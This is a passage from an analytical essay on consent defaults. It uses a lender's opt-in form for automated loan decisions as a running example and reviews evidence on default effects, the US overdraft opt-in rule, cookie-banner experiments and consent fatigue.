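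The obvious objection is that the default provides the protection, so a legislature could provide it without asking people for consent. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, distinguishes rules that empower people, such as consent requirements, from rules that protect them whatever they click, such as the duty to keep data secure. Since many people click "I agree" to any statement on a screen, Zuiderveen Borgesius wants more of the protective kind. Friction is also hard to preserve, because the company that needs the consent usually designs the form and wants it to be effortless. Asking for consent can also show little respect. Faden and Beauchamp report that health professionals sometimes talked of "consenting the patient", meaning getting a signature.

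These objections show that an opt-in rule needs other rules beside it, but not that people would be better off without it. A ban would overrule applicants who want the software, and having no rule would let the lender overrule those who don't.

### Influence is not control

Some defenders of defaults go further and deny that a default makes anyone's choice less free. No form is neutral, so if influence alone invalidated consent, no consent would be valid. Faden and Beauchamp ask only that other people not substantially control the decision. Solove also accepts persuasion, but objects to coercion and to much of the manipulation that falls between the two. A default looks milder than most manipulation, since the lender's applicants can choose either route with one tick.

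Whether a default's influence is harmless depends on what autonomy means. Lemken describes two ideas of autonomy in the literature on nudges, which are changes to choice architecture that steer people without removing options. Under the first, people keep their autonomy if they know their options and feel free to pick the one they think best. Under the second, they also need the capacity to deliberate and decide, and a default lets them skip both. Lemken's review also suggests that defaults work about as well when the designer discloses them. If so, they do not depend on concealment, which makes them harder to call a trick.

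But the claim that a default leaves people free applies only to those who noticed the box. Someone who never saw the line about software made no choice. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, that person did not authorise intentionally, so it makes little sense to ask whether they were free from control. A lender can therefore collect thousands of acceptances from people who chose nothing, even if everyone who did choose chose freely.

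A subtler reply is that defaults can change what people want. Lemken cites experiments in which a default's effect lasted after the default was removed, and suggests that people come to like what they are used to, even something as trivial as a thicker dessert. Applicants who have always dealt with loan officers may prefer them partly for that reason. Lemken's review favours active choice as a way to ease worries about both autonomy and welfare, by making everyone stop and answer, including people who don't care.

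### False yeses and false noes

The direction in which the default effect pushes people depends on the consent rule. An opt-out rule pushes toward false yeses, where people are on record as accepting something they would refuse on reflection, while an opt-in rule pushes toward false noes, where they are on record as refusing something they would accept.

| Rule | What the record shows for someone who does nothing | Error that inertia can cause |
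|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Refusal | False no |
| Opt-out | Acceptance | False yes |
| Active choice | No entry, because the form will not go through | Neither, though a hasty click can cause both |

The 20,000 applicants who accepted under the lender's opt-in system did so despite inertia, which favored doing nothing. Evidence of a default effect, however large, is therefore no reason to distrust their acceptances. A critic has to show that something else went wrong, such as applicants misreading the question, fearing what would happen if they refused, or giving in after the fifth request, and each claim needs its own evidence.

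The argument holds only if doing nothing leads to a no. It does on the lender's form, where an applicant can leave the box empty and press "submit". But a website may call itself opt-in and still cover the page until the visitor clicks either a large "accept" button or a small "settings" link. The visitor cannot ignore the request and carry on, and the easiest way out is a yes. A loan form that is formally opt-in can also produce false yeses. If the applicant has just ticked three compulsory boxes, for the terms, the credit check and the privacy notice, and the consent box looks the same, they may tick it out of habit. A regulator can check for these problems quite easily by asking whether the quickest path through the form ends in a refusal.

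Faden and Beauchamp's false positives are similar to false yeses, but not the same. Someone who ticks the fourth box out of habit, but would have agreed after thinking about it, is a false positive because they have not authorised anything. They are not a false yes, because the record matches what they want.

People who disagree about defaults often disagree about which of these errors matters. If consent is meant to authorise the decision, opt-out does very badly, because few of the 85,000 people it sends to the software did anything that could count as giving permission. Opt-in excludes hardly anyone who authorised the decision, since authorising it meant ticking the box. If consent is meant to give people the kind of decision they want, both errors count, and the comparison depends on what the silent applicants would have wanted.

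### Counting the consistent choosers

Researchers can partly measure people's preferences despite default effects. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to infer the preferences of people whom the default does not sway, even when each person is observed choosing only once.

Let *a* be the share of people who accept under opt-in and *b* the share who accept under opt-out. People who accept under opt-in have gone against the default, so they are consistent choosers who favour acceptance, and they make up *a* of the population. People who refuse under opt-out have also gone against the default, so they are consistent choosers who favour refusal, and they make up 1 − *b*. Everyone else, *b* − *a*, is default-sensitive. Among the consistent choosers, the share who favour acceptance is

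*a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*).

For the lender, *a* is 20% and *b* is 85%, so 65% are default-sensitive. Among the consistent choosers, 20/35, or about 57%, favour the software. Goldin and Reck give the example of an internet company that wants to use customers' data for advertising, where 40% agree under opt-in and 65% under opt-out. In that case, 75% of customers choose consistently, and about 53% of those would share their data.

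The result depends on four assumptions, and the lender could violate any of them.

One condition is that the default must not change what people want. A form can meet it even if ticking a box is a nuisance, because the nuisance affects what people do, not which outcome they prefer.

The groups that see the opt-in and opt-out forms must be similar. Comparing one year's applicants with the next year's is risky, because a rise in interest rates between the two could change who applies. Assigning the forms to applicants at random would solve this. In the EU, however, the lender could not lawfully rely on the opt-out form as consent, so it might have to run that half of the experiment as a survey.

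The formula works only if people who choose the same way under both rules are choosing what they prefer. If every applicant believes that "automated decision" means a loan officer using a computer, they may make the same mistaken choice under both rules. The formula cannot detect that mistake, so it can complement a comprehension check but cannot replace one.

Finally, the formula requires that no applicants reject the default just because it is the default. Some suspicious applicants might do this, asking for software on one form and for staff on the other. Suppose 5% do. The formula counts them in both groups, so only 15% of applicants consistently want software and 10% consistently want staff. The real share in favour of software is then 60%, not the formula's 57%. Goldin and Reck prove that contrary choosers always move the formula's answer towards one half. The lender can therefore still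 conclude that most consistent choosers favour the software, even if it cannot rule out contrary ones.

### What the 65% want

The formula doesn't measure what the other 65,000 applicants, the default-sensitive group, prefer. If they would all prefer a loan officer, only 20% of all applicants want the software, and if they would all prefer the software, 85% do. The true figure lies between these two acceptance rates, or between 5% and 100% without the assumption about contrary choosers. For most applicants to want the software, about 46% of the default-sensitive group would have to want it, and the lender's two years of records don't show whether they do.

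Why people follow defaults affects how far the 65,000 are likely to depart from the 57 to 43 split among consistent choosers. Goldin and Reck give two accounts. In the first, whether someone follows a default depends on personal traits such as education or experience. The applicants who follow the lender's default might then be those least used to dealing with banks, who might gain the most from talking to a loan officer. In the second, people pay attention when the stakes are high enough to justify the effort. An applicant who knows there is a mistake in their credit file will look for the box, and those who stay silent are mostly people for whom it makes little difference. Acceptance rates can be identical under both accounts, but putting silent applicants on the wrong route may do serious harm under the first and only trivial harm under the second.

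One way to narrow the range is to group applicants by characteristics such as age, income and previous loans, and assume that the silent members of each group have the same preferences as its consistent choosers. Another is to randomly vary something that affects attention but not preference, such as time pressure. If some applicants stop following the default when they have more time, their choices reveal what that part of the silent group wants. Goldin and Reck applied their methods to enrolment in company pension plans and found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol. At least in that case, assuming that the silent were like everyone else would have given the wrong answer.

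A legislature may have to choose a default before anyone has done this work. Let *q* be the share of the 65,000 who would accept the software on reflection. Opt-in then produces 65,000 × *q* false noes, and opt-out produces 65,000 × (1 − *q*) false yeses. If *q* is 57%, that is about 37,000 false noes against 28,000 false yeses, so opt-out produces fewer mistakes. But the mistakes are not equally bad. Someone wrongly counted as a no waits up to three days for an answer, while someone wrongly counted as a yes may lose the chance to explain a mistake in the file before the software rejects the application. If a false yes is twice as bad as a false no, opt-out's 28,000 errors do as much harm as 56,000 false noes, and opt-in is better. In general, opt-in does less harm as long as *q* is below *y* / (*y* + *n*), where *y* is the harm of a false yes and *n* the harm of a false no. With *y* twice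 *n*, the cut-off is two thirds.

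## How a default changes what people choose

In the lender example, switching the form from opt-in to opt-out moved 65% of applicants from a loan officer to the software. That figure was illustrative, and measured default effects average less than half that size. In a few experiments, fewer people chose an option when it was the default. A default's effect on a real consent form would depend partly on why people stick with defaults.

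### Ease, endorsement and endowment

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, work with three explanations, which they call ease, endorsement and endowment.

Ease affects choices because keeping the default takes no effort, and fewer people switch when switching is more trouble. The lender's applicants can switch by ticking one box, so ease alone should stop few of those who have noticed the box from switching. It would stop many more if they had to phone a branch to ask for a loan officer.

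Effort also includes finding out which option is better. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, distinguish the "mechanical" effort of ticking a box from the effort of learning enough to tick it wisely, which can be far greater. They argue that many people who haven't learned enough reject the default on a hunch, and call this "uninformed opt-out". If so, some of the 20,000 applicants who ticked the lender's opt-in box were guessing.

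Endorsement means that people take the default as advice from whoever set it, so its effect depends on trust. Customers who distrust the lender have a reason to do the opposite of the default. A job applicant may see the default as a hint about what the employer wants, and might find it difficult to ask for a human. People could take a legally required default as the regulator's advice, but only if they know that the regulator chose it.

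Endowment means people treat the default as something they already have and judge the other options against it. Losses tend to weigh more than gains of the same size, so people are reluctant to give up the default. Someone whose manager has always written their annual review would probably see opting in to software as giving up human judgement, which should make them slow to do it. A first-time loan applicant has no such history, so the lender's wording could set the starting point. For example, "Keep your one-minute decision" presents software as the default even if the opt-in box is unticked.

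### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled the experiments they could find, up to May 2017, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. The pool had 58 sets of results covering 73,675 participants, more than half of whom were in a single set. The average effect was *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

Cohen's *d* expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, which is hard to picture for a box that people either tick or don't. For yes-or-no choices, the usual conversion is

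*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

where *p*₁ is the share who accept under opt-out and *p*₂ the share who accept under opt-in. If 20% of the lender's applicants accept software under opt-in, a *d* of 0.68 means that about 52% accept it under opt-out. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 44% and 59%. The same *d* is worth fewer points when hardly anyone accepts to begin with, and would raise 5% to about 29%. In the experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, the gap averaged 27 percentage points.

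On these figures, the default would determine the route for about 32,000 of the lender's 100,000 applicants, not 65,000. That is still about a third of them.

The confidence interval describes the average effect, and the effect of a new form could easily fall outside it. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the reverse. Jachimowicz and colleagues put *I*² at 98%, which means that almost all the variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance. Nearly two thirds of the variation was between studies in the same article, so even one research team testing several defaults could get very different results.

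Defaults had a larger effect on decisions about buying a product or service, by about 0.73 on the *d* scale after allowing for other features of the studies. They seemed to work less well for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people may have weaker preferences about products than about the environment. A loan is a consumer product, so the lender might expect a larger effect than average. But applicants are choosing who should judge them, and they may feel more strongly about that than about which loan to buy. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no reliable difference between online and offline choices, or between laboratory and field experiments.

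To see which explanation mattered most, two trained coders rated how far each study's design relied on ease, endorsement and endowment. Studies that relied more on endorsement or endowment had larger effects. Surprisingly, ease made no measurable difference, but few of the experiments made switching any harder than ticking a box. The coders also judged only the forms and did not ask participants what they had thought. After these adjustments *I*² was still 92%, so nobody can yet predict a consent form's default effect from the form with much confidence.

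### Reasons to expect less

Published experiments may overstate the effect of defaults, because journals prefer striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this bias and found, if anything, the opposite. Their method suggested that eight studies with large effects were missing, and adding estimates for them raised the average effect to 0.80. But they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

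The dispute has since widened to nudges of every kind. In 2022 a meta-analysis of more than 200 publications found a moderate average effect, but Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied that no evidence of an effect remained after they corrected for publication bias. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, while those tested by two large American "nudge units" raised it by 1.4. Hardly any of those government trials changed a default, so their results apply more to reminder letters than to opt-in boxes. They are still a good reason not to expect a 27-point effect from a routine government or company form.

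A default's effect also depends on how long people take to decide. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) gave participants a ten-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to charity. Some would donate unless they clicked to refuse, and others would donate only if they clicked to agree. The default to donate raised donations when people decided quickly, and had little or no effect when they took longer. In some experiments the quick group had only two seconds. The pattern held even when participants did not know their time was short.

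A choice over ten cents is unlikely to produce the same numbers as a mortgage application. But the finding suggests putting the consent question on its own page early in the application, rather than beside the "submit" button at the end, when people want to be finished.

Defaults can also backfire when people have time to think and something to worry about. White and colleagues cite a study of whether parents would have their sons vaccinated against human papillomavirus. When the default was vaccination, 52% agreed, compared with 75% when the default was no vaccination. They also cite an experiment in which sceptical shoppers moved away from a seller's default settings. If customers distrust a lender, pre-selecting the software might therefore lead some of them to choose a loan officer instead.

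### Pensions, where almost everyone wants the default to work

The best-known successful use of a default is in workplace pensions. In a classic American study that White and colleagues describe, 86% of new employees joined the company plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. Policymakers have copied the idea many times since.

But people who stay in a plan because of the default can still change how much they contribute. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar report that roughly 60% of employees changed a default contribution of zero, and a similar share changed a default of 3% of pay. They argue that most of these employees had only a vague sense that the preset figure was wrong for them.

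Automatic enrolment raises long-run savings by less than the jump in enrolment suggests. In 2024 James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues studied nine American plans, allowing for people who change jobs and withdraw their money. They estimated that automatic enrolment raised saving by about 0.6% of income in the long run. The original finding about who joins still stands, but a default can make many more people say yes on record while changing the outcome much less.

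Pensions are also an unusually favourable setting for defaults. The employer, the pension provider and most employees all gain from higher enrolment, so nobody has much reason to talk people out of it. When a consent rule is meant to restrain the company asking for consent, that company does have a reason to talk people out of the default.

### The American overdraft rule

The closest real case to the lender's opt-in form is a US rule on bank overdrafts that took effect in 2010. The rule required customers' consent, but it left the asking to banks, which profited when customers agreed.

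Before 2010, most American banks covered payments larger than the account balance, and charged a fee, without asking the customer first. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) cites figures from 2006 showing a median card overdraft of about $20 and a median fee of $27. If the customer repaid after a week, the fee equaled an annual interest rate of more than 7,000%. About 14% of customers paid more than 90% of all overdraft fees.

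Under the new rule, banks could charge for overdrafts at cash machines and on one-off card payments only if the customer had opted in. The rule did not cover cheques or regular payments. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the rule, cited the success of automatic pension enrolment and expected most people to stay with the default. It also expected banks to try to get round the rule, so it required them to describe the service and its fees in a separate notice, get the customer's active consent, confirm it afterwards and offer the same account terms to customers who did not agree.

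Willis argues that the banks, acting largely within the rule, reversed each of the usual advantages of a default. They made it easy to say yes, with prepaid reply cards and buttons on cash machines, and had new customers tick either "yes" or "no", so refusing took as much effort as agreeing. They made it tiresome not to answer by repeatedly asking existing customers by post, by phone, in the branch and when they logged in to online banking. In one survey, almost half of those who had opted in said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

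Banks were also allowed to ask customers for consent before the rule took effect, so they could present opting in as keeping the account as it was. One flyer read "Stay protected". A bank employee said this approach got "an almost definite yes" because people are scared of change. Several banks also endorsed the service by telling customers that most people preferred to have it.

Many customers misunderstood the question. Nearly two thirds of those who had opted in said they did so partly to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the rule did not affect. Sixty per cent wanted to avoid a fee for a declined card payment, though there was no such fee. In a 2012 survey, more than half of the people who had paid one of the fees covered by the rule in the previous year did not believe they had ever agreed to it.

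The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, later gathered data from a group of large banks. At the end of 2010, 15.2% of accounts had opted in (CFPB, 2013). The rate rose steeply with the number of times the customer had recently overdrawn or had a payment refused for lack of funds.

| Overdrafts or refused payments, January to June 2010 | Share of accounts | Opted in by December 2010 |
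|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% |
| 1 to 3 | 10.3% | 27.1% |
| 4 to 10 | 5.6% | 34.6% |
| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% |

About 85% of accounts kept the default, but frequent overdrafters, whom the Federal Reserve most wanted to protect, were the least likely to keep it. One explanation is that they value the service and know they will need it. Another is that banks aimed their marketing at the customers who brought in the most fees. The differences between banks support the second explanation, at least in part. Among the heaviest overdrafters, 66% opted in at the two banks with the highest rates and 16% at the two with the lowest. The banks' customers no doubt differed, but it is hard to believe that their preferences differed that much.

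Opting in was expensive. Among the heaviest overdrafters, fees fell by $453 per account in the second half of 2010 for those who had not opted in, but by only $107 for those who had. The CFPB treats the difference of $347 (the figures are rounded) as a rough measure of what customers saved by not opting in. It says this could be too high, because customers who expected to overdraw more may have been more likely to opt in.

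Willis, who had only early data, judged that the rule had largely failed. Sarin (2019), in *Making Consumer Finance Work*, used a decade of data from every American bank and zip code and concluded that the overdraft reform made consumers better off. The two conclusions can be reconciled. Most customers never answered, and the default spared them fees they had not asked for. But the CFPB's *Frequent Overdrafters* (2017) later found that about 8% of accounts still paid almost 75% of overdraft fees, and that opted-in accounts were three times as likely to have more than ten overdrafts a year. Extra overdrafts explain only part of the extra fees. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues third report on checking account overdraft services* (2017) notes that the median frequent overdrafter who had not opted in had only four fewer overdrafts a year than one who had, but paid 13 fewer fees.

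Banks argue that people who overdraw often need the money. The Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group, says that fewer than 10% of frequent overdrafters would be willing to forgo the transaction instead of overdrawing. Yet in a survey that Willis cites, more than half of very frequent overdrafters would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. The answer may depend on whether the question mentions the fee. Willis concedes that the banks' tactics do not prove that any given customer chose badly, since people can make the right decision for the wrong reason.

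CFPB's *Improper Overdraft Opt-In Practices* (2024) reports that examiners found some institutions had no evidence that customers had opted in before being charged overdraft fees. The CFPB told enforcers that missing records could help to prove a violation, but withdrew that guidance in May 2025, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-05* (2024) from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The opt-in rule stayed in place.

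### When a protective default slips

Willis concludes that a default meant to protect people will not hold when a motivated firm opposes it, the firm has access to the customer, the decision is confusing and people are unsure what they want. All four conditions could apply to the lender's form, because software is cheaper than loan officers, the lender writes the form, "automated decision" is an unfamiliar phrase, and few applicants have thought about who should judge them.

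The lender may have less reason to push for consent, though. A customer who opts in to overdraft fees could bring in hundreds of dollars a year, whereas one who agrees to a decision by software saves perhaps an hour of a loan officer's time. A company will probably push harder when it gains more from consent, so an opt-in rule is likely to work better for a lender with a few large loans than for a platform that would otherwise need thousands of reviewers.

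A legislature could regulate the form. Willis considers rules that would stop firms from exploiting known biases, make people spend time under the default before leaving it, or require them to go through an intermediary. Each makes the default stronger and the choice less free, which undermines the reason for using a default. In the United States, constitutional protection for commercial speech would also limit what regulators could do about marketing. Willis therefore wants substantive rules alongside these defaults, such as limits on what the firm may do even to people who agree.

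### Who sets the opt-out on a website

None of the cases so far involves a default about AI. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, November 2026) comes closer, though it concerns the use of data for AI training, not decisions about people. EU copyright law lets developers mine lawfully accessible web pages unless the rightholder opts out, which website owners can do with a line of code that crawlers read. Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for such opt-outs.

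Whether a site had an opt-out depended heavily on the company that supplied its software. When the supplier switched the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. The online shop platform Shoptet alone accounted for 78% of all the opt-outs on the Czech list. Without Shoptet's opt-outs, the share of Czech sites opting out would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%.

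The gap is much larger than a typical default effect in an experiment, but it is not a clean measurement of one. The suppliers serve different kinds of customers, and nobody assigned sites to them at random. Lawenda did not ask owners what they wanted, and some may never have heard of the setting. Small shops might also prefer to stay visible to AI systems. The study does show that a count of opt-outs can mostly reflect suppliers' decisions, which Lawenda calls "delegated consent". It is legally unsettled whether such a setting counts as the rightholder's own decision.

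The default here is refusal, so owners of Shoptet sites who leave it unchanged get protection that few would have arranged for themselves. A default could also work against job applicants. If thousands of small employers bought the same recruitment software with "candidate agrees to automated screening" already selected, one product manager would have set the default for all of them.

### Making everyone answer

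White and colleagues describe an online experiment that compared active choice with both defaults. Participants imagined moving to a new state and said whether they would be organ donors. When donation was the default, 82% agreed, compared with 42% when it was not and 79% when they had to choose. Apparently, many willing donors had stayed with the opt-in default of not donating. If the lender's applicants behaved the same way, most of those who stayed silent under opt-in would have accepted the software. But automated decisions may not follow this pattern, and the active-choice figure could just as well be close to the opt-in one.

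The overdraft rule gives some idea of what happens when customers must answer a question from a firm with a stake in the answer. Regulators let banks require new customers to say yes or no to overdraft coverage when they opened an account. By the end of 2011, customers had opted in on 22.3% of accounts opened that year, compared with 16.1% of all accounts. The CFPB thinks this is probably because staff could get an answer in person, usually in a branch. The average for new accounts was about 45% at the two banks with the highest rates and 13% at the two with the lowest. Requiring an answer still leaves plenty of room for the salesperson, the wording and the order of the buttons to influence it.

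Requiring people to make an active choice does not tell them which option is better, so some may click whichever comes first just to get to the next page. It also takes time from people who do not care, which seems reasonable for a mortgage but much less so for every form a person fills in.

These problems are smaller when the company gains nothing from the answer, or when a regulator writes the question. The lender could also randomise the order of the two buttons. If 60% of applicants choose software when it comes first and only 45% when it comes second, at least 15% are responding to the layout. A regulator could not measure this effect from a single version of the form.

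## What cookie banners show about repeated requests for consent

Websites in Europe must get visitors' consent before storing most cookies, the small files in a browser that let advertisers follow people from site to site. The rule comes from the EU's ePrivacy Directive, and the GDPR's definition of consent requires visitors to actively agree. Cookie banners are the largest trial of opt-in consent so far, in both the number of requests and the number of people asked.

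The law sets the default, but the website designs the request, often earns money when visitors consent, and may ask again on a later visit. A lender seeking consent to automated decisions would have similar advantages, which American banks used to weaken the overdraft default among their most profitable customers. Cookie banners provide evidence about repeated requests that the overdraft rule could not, because one person may answer dozens of banners in a week.

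### Early experiments

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the cookie banner on a German shopping site and recorded how more than 80,000 visitors responded. More people accepted when offered a plain yes or no than when asked to approve each type of cookie or each company separately. The researchers concluded that if sites followed the GDPR's principles strictly, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to cookies from outside companies.

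Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, collected the banners on popular British websites and judged that only 11.8% met minimal European requirements. In their experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) tested several cookie banner designs on nearly 4,000 people in France. A banner that highlighted refusal lowered acceptance substantially, and the design people saw first affected their later answers, even on neutral banners.

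Design mattered in all of these studies, but they covered one shop, 40 volunteers and an artificial task. None of them shows how people answer banners across the web in an ordinary week.

### Six banners at random

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, came closer to that. Their analysis covers 563 American adults who installed a browser extension. When a participant reached a new site, the extension showed its own banner, replacing the site's if there was one, and passed the answer on to the site where it could. Participants first visited 20 sites the researchers had picked, from Facebook to little-known ones, and then browsed as usual for a week.

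On each new site, the extension showed a banner in one of six designs, chosen at random. The neutral design had three plain buttons, for settings, "accept all" and "reject all". One design left out "reject", so visitors had to open the settings to refuse, and another left out "accept". A fourth moved "accept" to the top, and a fifth moved "reject" there. The last put "accept" at the top in a bright colour and greyed out the other buttons. Visitors could also close any banner by clicking an X.

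With the neutral banner, people accepted all cookies on 65% of directed visits and 61% of ordinary ones. They refused on 24% of directed visits and 14% of ordinary ones, and closed the banner without choosing on 8% and 22%. The table gives the results for ordinary browsing, with each design's effect shown as the difference in percentage points from the neutral banner.

| Banner | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed without choosing |
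|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject" hidden | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Accept" hidden | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept" first | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Accept" first and highlighted | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Reject" first | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |

Hiding the "reject" option cut refusals by about two thirds in ordinary browsing and by 17.8 percentage points, or about three quarters, on the directed visits. The colour and order of the options had little effect, which conflicts with the French result on highlighting refusal. Regulators who must choose what to police would probably do better to check that each option is one click away than to argue about colours.

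Hiding "accept" in the settings menu had an even larger effect, reducing acceptance from 61% to about 18%, although opening the menu took only about four extra seconds. Most people who accepted cookies, and most who rejected them, did not care enough about the choice to open a menu.

Goldin and Reck's formula for consistent choosers roughly estimates what the more determined people wanted. In ordinary browsing, about 18% accepted cookies even when accepting was harder, and about 5% refused even when refusing was harder, so some 80% of the determined group favoured cookies. But this group accounts for less than a quarter of visits, and the calculation leaves out people who closed the banner or allowed only some cookies.

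These acceptance rates may also be higher than the general public's. People who let an extension record their browsing for $7.50 probably mind tracking less than most people. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of self-selection may have biased their results.

### Closing the banner

In the survey at the end of the study, 52.2% of participants believed that clicking the X to close a banner meant refusing cookies, and 21.7% believed it meant accepting them. American websites normally treat it as acceptance, even when the person meant to refuse.

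European regulators disagree about what closing a cookie banner means. According to Farronato and colleagues, Italy and Sweden treat it as indecision, while France and Luxembourg treat it as a refusal. A lender could avoid this ambiguity by printing beside the consent box, for example, "If you leave this empty, a member of staff will decide".

### Why the model favours an "accept" default

Farronato and colleagues used the experiment to estimate how much each arrangement is worth to users. In their model, every option has a value to the person, and refusing all cookies counts as zero. People usually pick the option with the highest value, but a random element sometimes tips them towards another. If the options have values *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, the probability of choosing option *k* is

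*P*(*k*) = exp(*u*ₖ) / Σ exp(*u*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options on the banner.

The estimates divide users into three types. "Acceptors", 45% of users, value accepting at 2.66, which makes them about 14 times as likely to accept as to refuse when both buttons are in view. "Discerners", 37% of users, value it at 1.21 and are more willing than the others to customise their settings. "Rejectors", 18% of users, value it at −4.96 and almost never accept on purpose. For acceptors, the burden of opening the settings is 2.90, which exceeds the value they place on accepting and explains why acceptance fell sharply when the accept button disappeared.

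Farronato and colleagues converted this to dollars by valuing the extra seconds in the settings menu at each participant's approximate hourly wage. The table shows their estimates of what each policy is worth per person per week. Only the differences between rows are meaningful, because the model's zero point is arbitrary.

| Policy | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
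| "Reject" hidden, closing accepts (common in the US) | $2.03 | $2.69 | −$2.63 | $3.43 |
| Neutral banner, closing refuses (the EU norm) | $2.58 | $2.66 | $0.91 | $3.28 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts | $2.65 | $2.92 | −$0.12 | $3.63 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts and everyone knows it | $2.89 | $3.10 | $0.60 | $3.73 |
| One choice for the whole browser | $6.63 | $6.94 | $5.03 | $7.01 |

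Among the banners, a neutral design that accepts cookies by default does best because most users like cookies at least a little, and those who close the banner get the default. But it beats the European arrangement by only seven cents a week on average, and it costs users who reject cookies about a dollar. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether small gains for many people should outweigh a larger loss for a minority.

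The seven-cent figure may also be based on an error. When Farronato and colleagues describe the model, they reverse the survey shares, saying that 52% believe closing a banner means accepting. This may be only a mistake in the text, but if they used the reversed shares in the calculation, the model underestimates how many people close a banner to refuse, and the advantage of the "accept" default might disappear.

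The result would not transfer easily to loans, because wrongly recording consent there can do far more harm than an unwanted advertising cookie. European law also rules out treating a closed banner as consent, since closing it is not a clear affirmative act.

### One choice for the whole browser

In the model, every banner did far worse than a single setting that applies to all websites. The gap between that setting and the best banner is $3.74 a week, nearly all of it the value of people's time. People spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner in ordinary browsing and visited about 53 sites a week. That comes to about six and a half minutes a week, worth $4 at the average American wage of $36 an hour. A banner would have to take no more than 0.64 seconds to match the single setting.

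The single setting prevents people from treating sites differently, but they lose little, because acceptance varied more than five times as much between people as between sites. People accepted somewhat more often on sites they knew, and less often on adult, political and government sites. In the survey, 62.4% of participants said they would prefer a tool that answered every banner for them, and 13.4% preferred to choose site by site.

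The size of the gain is less convincing than its direction. According to the model, even people who accept cookies would be better off with a browser that refused every cookie than with the best banner, so saving a few seconds per site would be worth more to them than all the cookies they want. The model's estimate of how much people value their time is based on their reluctance to open a settings menu, but some may have missed the menu or found it confusing. The model also values seconds of idle browsing as if they were working time. The $4 figure assumes a banner on every site every week, although a site that remembers the answer doesn't need to show the banner again.

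### Testing consent fatigue

When the European Commission proposed changes to the cookie rules, it said it wanted to "limit consent fatigue", as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The phrase can refer to three effects, and the evidence differs for each: repeated requests may make people pay less attention, waste their time, or teach them that refusing is pointless.

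Farronato and colleagues tested the claim about attention by varying how often banners appeared. Half the participants saw a banner at most once every ten minutes, on 53% of the sites they visited, and the other half at most once an hour, on 30%. The estimated difference in acceptance between the groups was under one percentage point, with a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Farronato and colleagues add that the two frequencies may be too close together to reveal fatigue. The experiment also lasted only a week and involved Americans, who see fewer banners than Europeans do, so it provides little evidence about people who have been dismissing banners for eight years.

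Other figures from the study suggest that attention does fade. People closed the banner without choosing far more often in ordinary browsing than on the directed visits. Over the week, the share of banners they closed this way also rose by about two percentage points for every ten further sites they visited. But neither difference came from random assignment, and Farronato and colleagues think the trend most likely arose because participants lost interest in the study.

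*Reconsidering Privacy Choices*, by Kormylo and Adjerid, examines whether repetition makes people more or less likely to follow a default. The 1,526 participants filled in three questionnaires about crime, sex and romance. Before each one, they could log in to a research profile, which linked their answers to their demographic details, or continue as a guest. In the first round, 92% of the group with logging in preselected logged in, compared with 51% of the group with the guest option preselected and 81% of a third group, which had no default and had to choose.

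Some participants also saw a statement that their decision was final, or that they could change it. Among those who did not, the effect of the defaults grew slightly with each round.

| Form (no statement about changing one's mind) | Logged in, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in preselected | 92% | 95% | 96% |
| Active choice | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Guest preselected | 58% | 55% | 55% |

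The gap between the two defaults widened from 34 points to about 40, while responses barely changed among the people who had to choose. So people did not learn to resist a default with practice, at least over three rounds in one sitting. The results also suggest that repetition may affect active choices less.

When a statement told people that their decision was final or that they could change it, the guest default was about 11 points stronger from the beginning, and the gap did not widen. The evidence for this is weak, but Kormylo and Adjerid suspect that any mention of changing one's mind alerts people to a risk. European companies have to tell people that they can withdraw their consent, so an opt-in form that does so might collect fewer acceptances than its designer expects.

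The claim about lost time is the best supported, even if the dollar figures are too high. But it concerns the burden of consent rather than its validity, since a person can spend seven seconds on a banner and still mean their answer.

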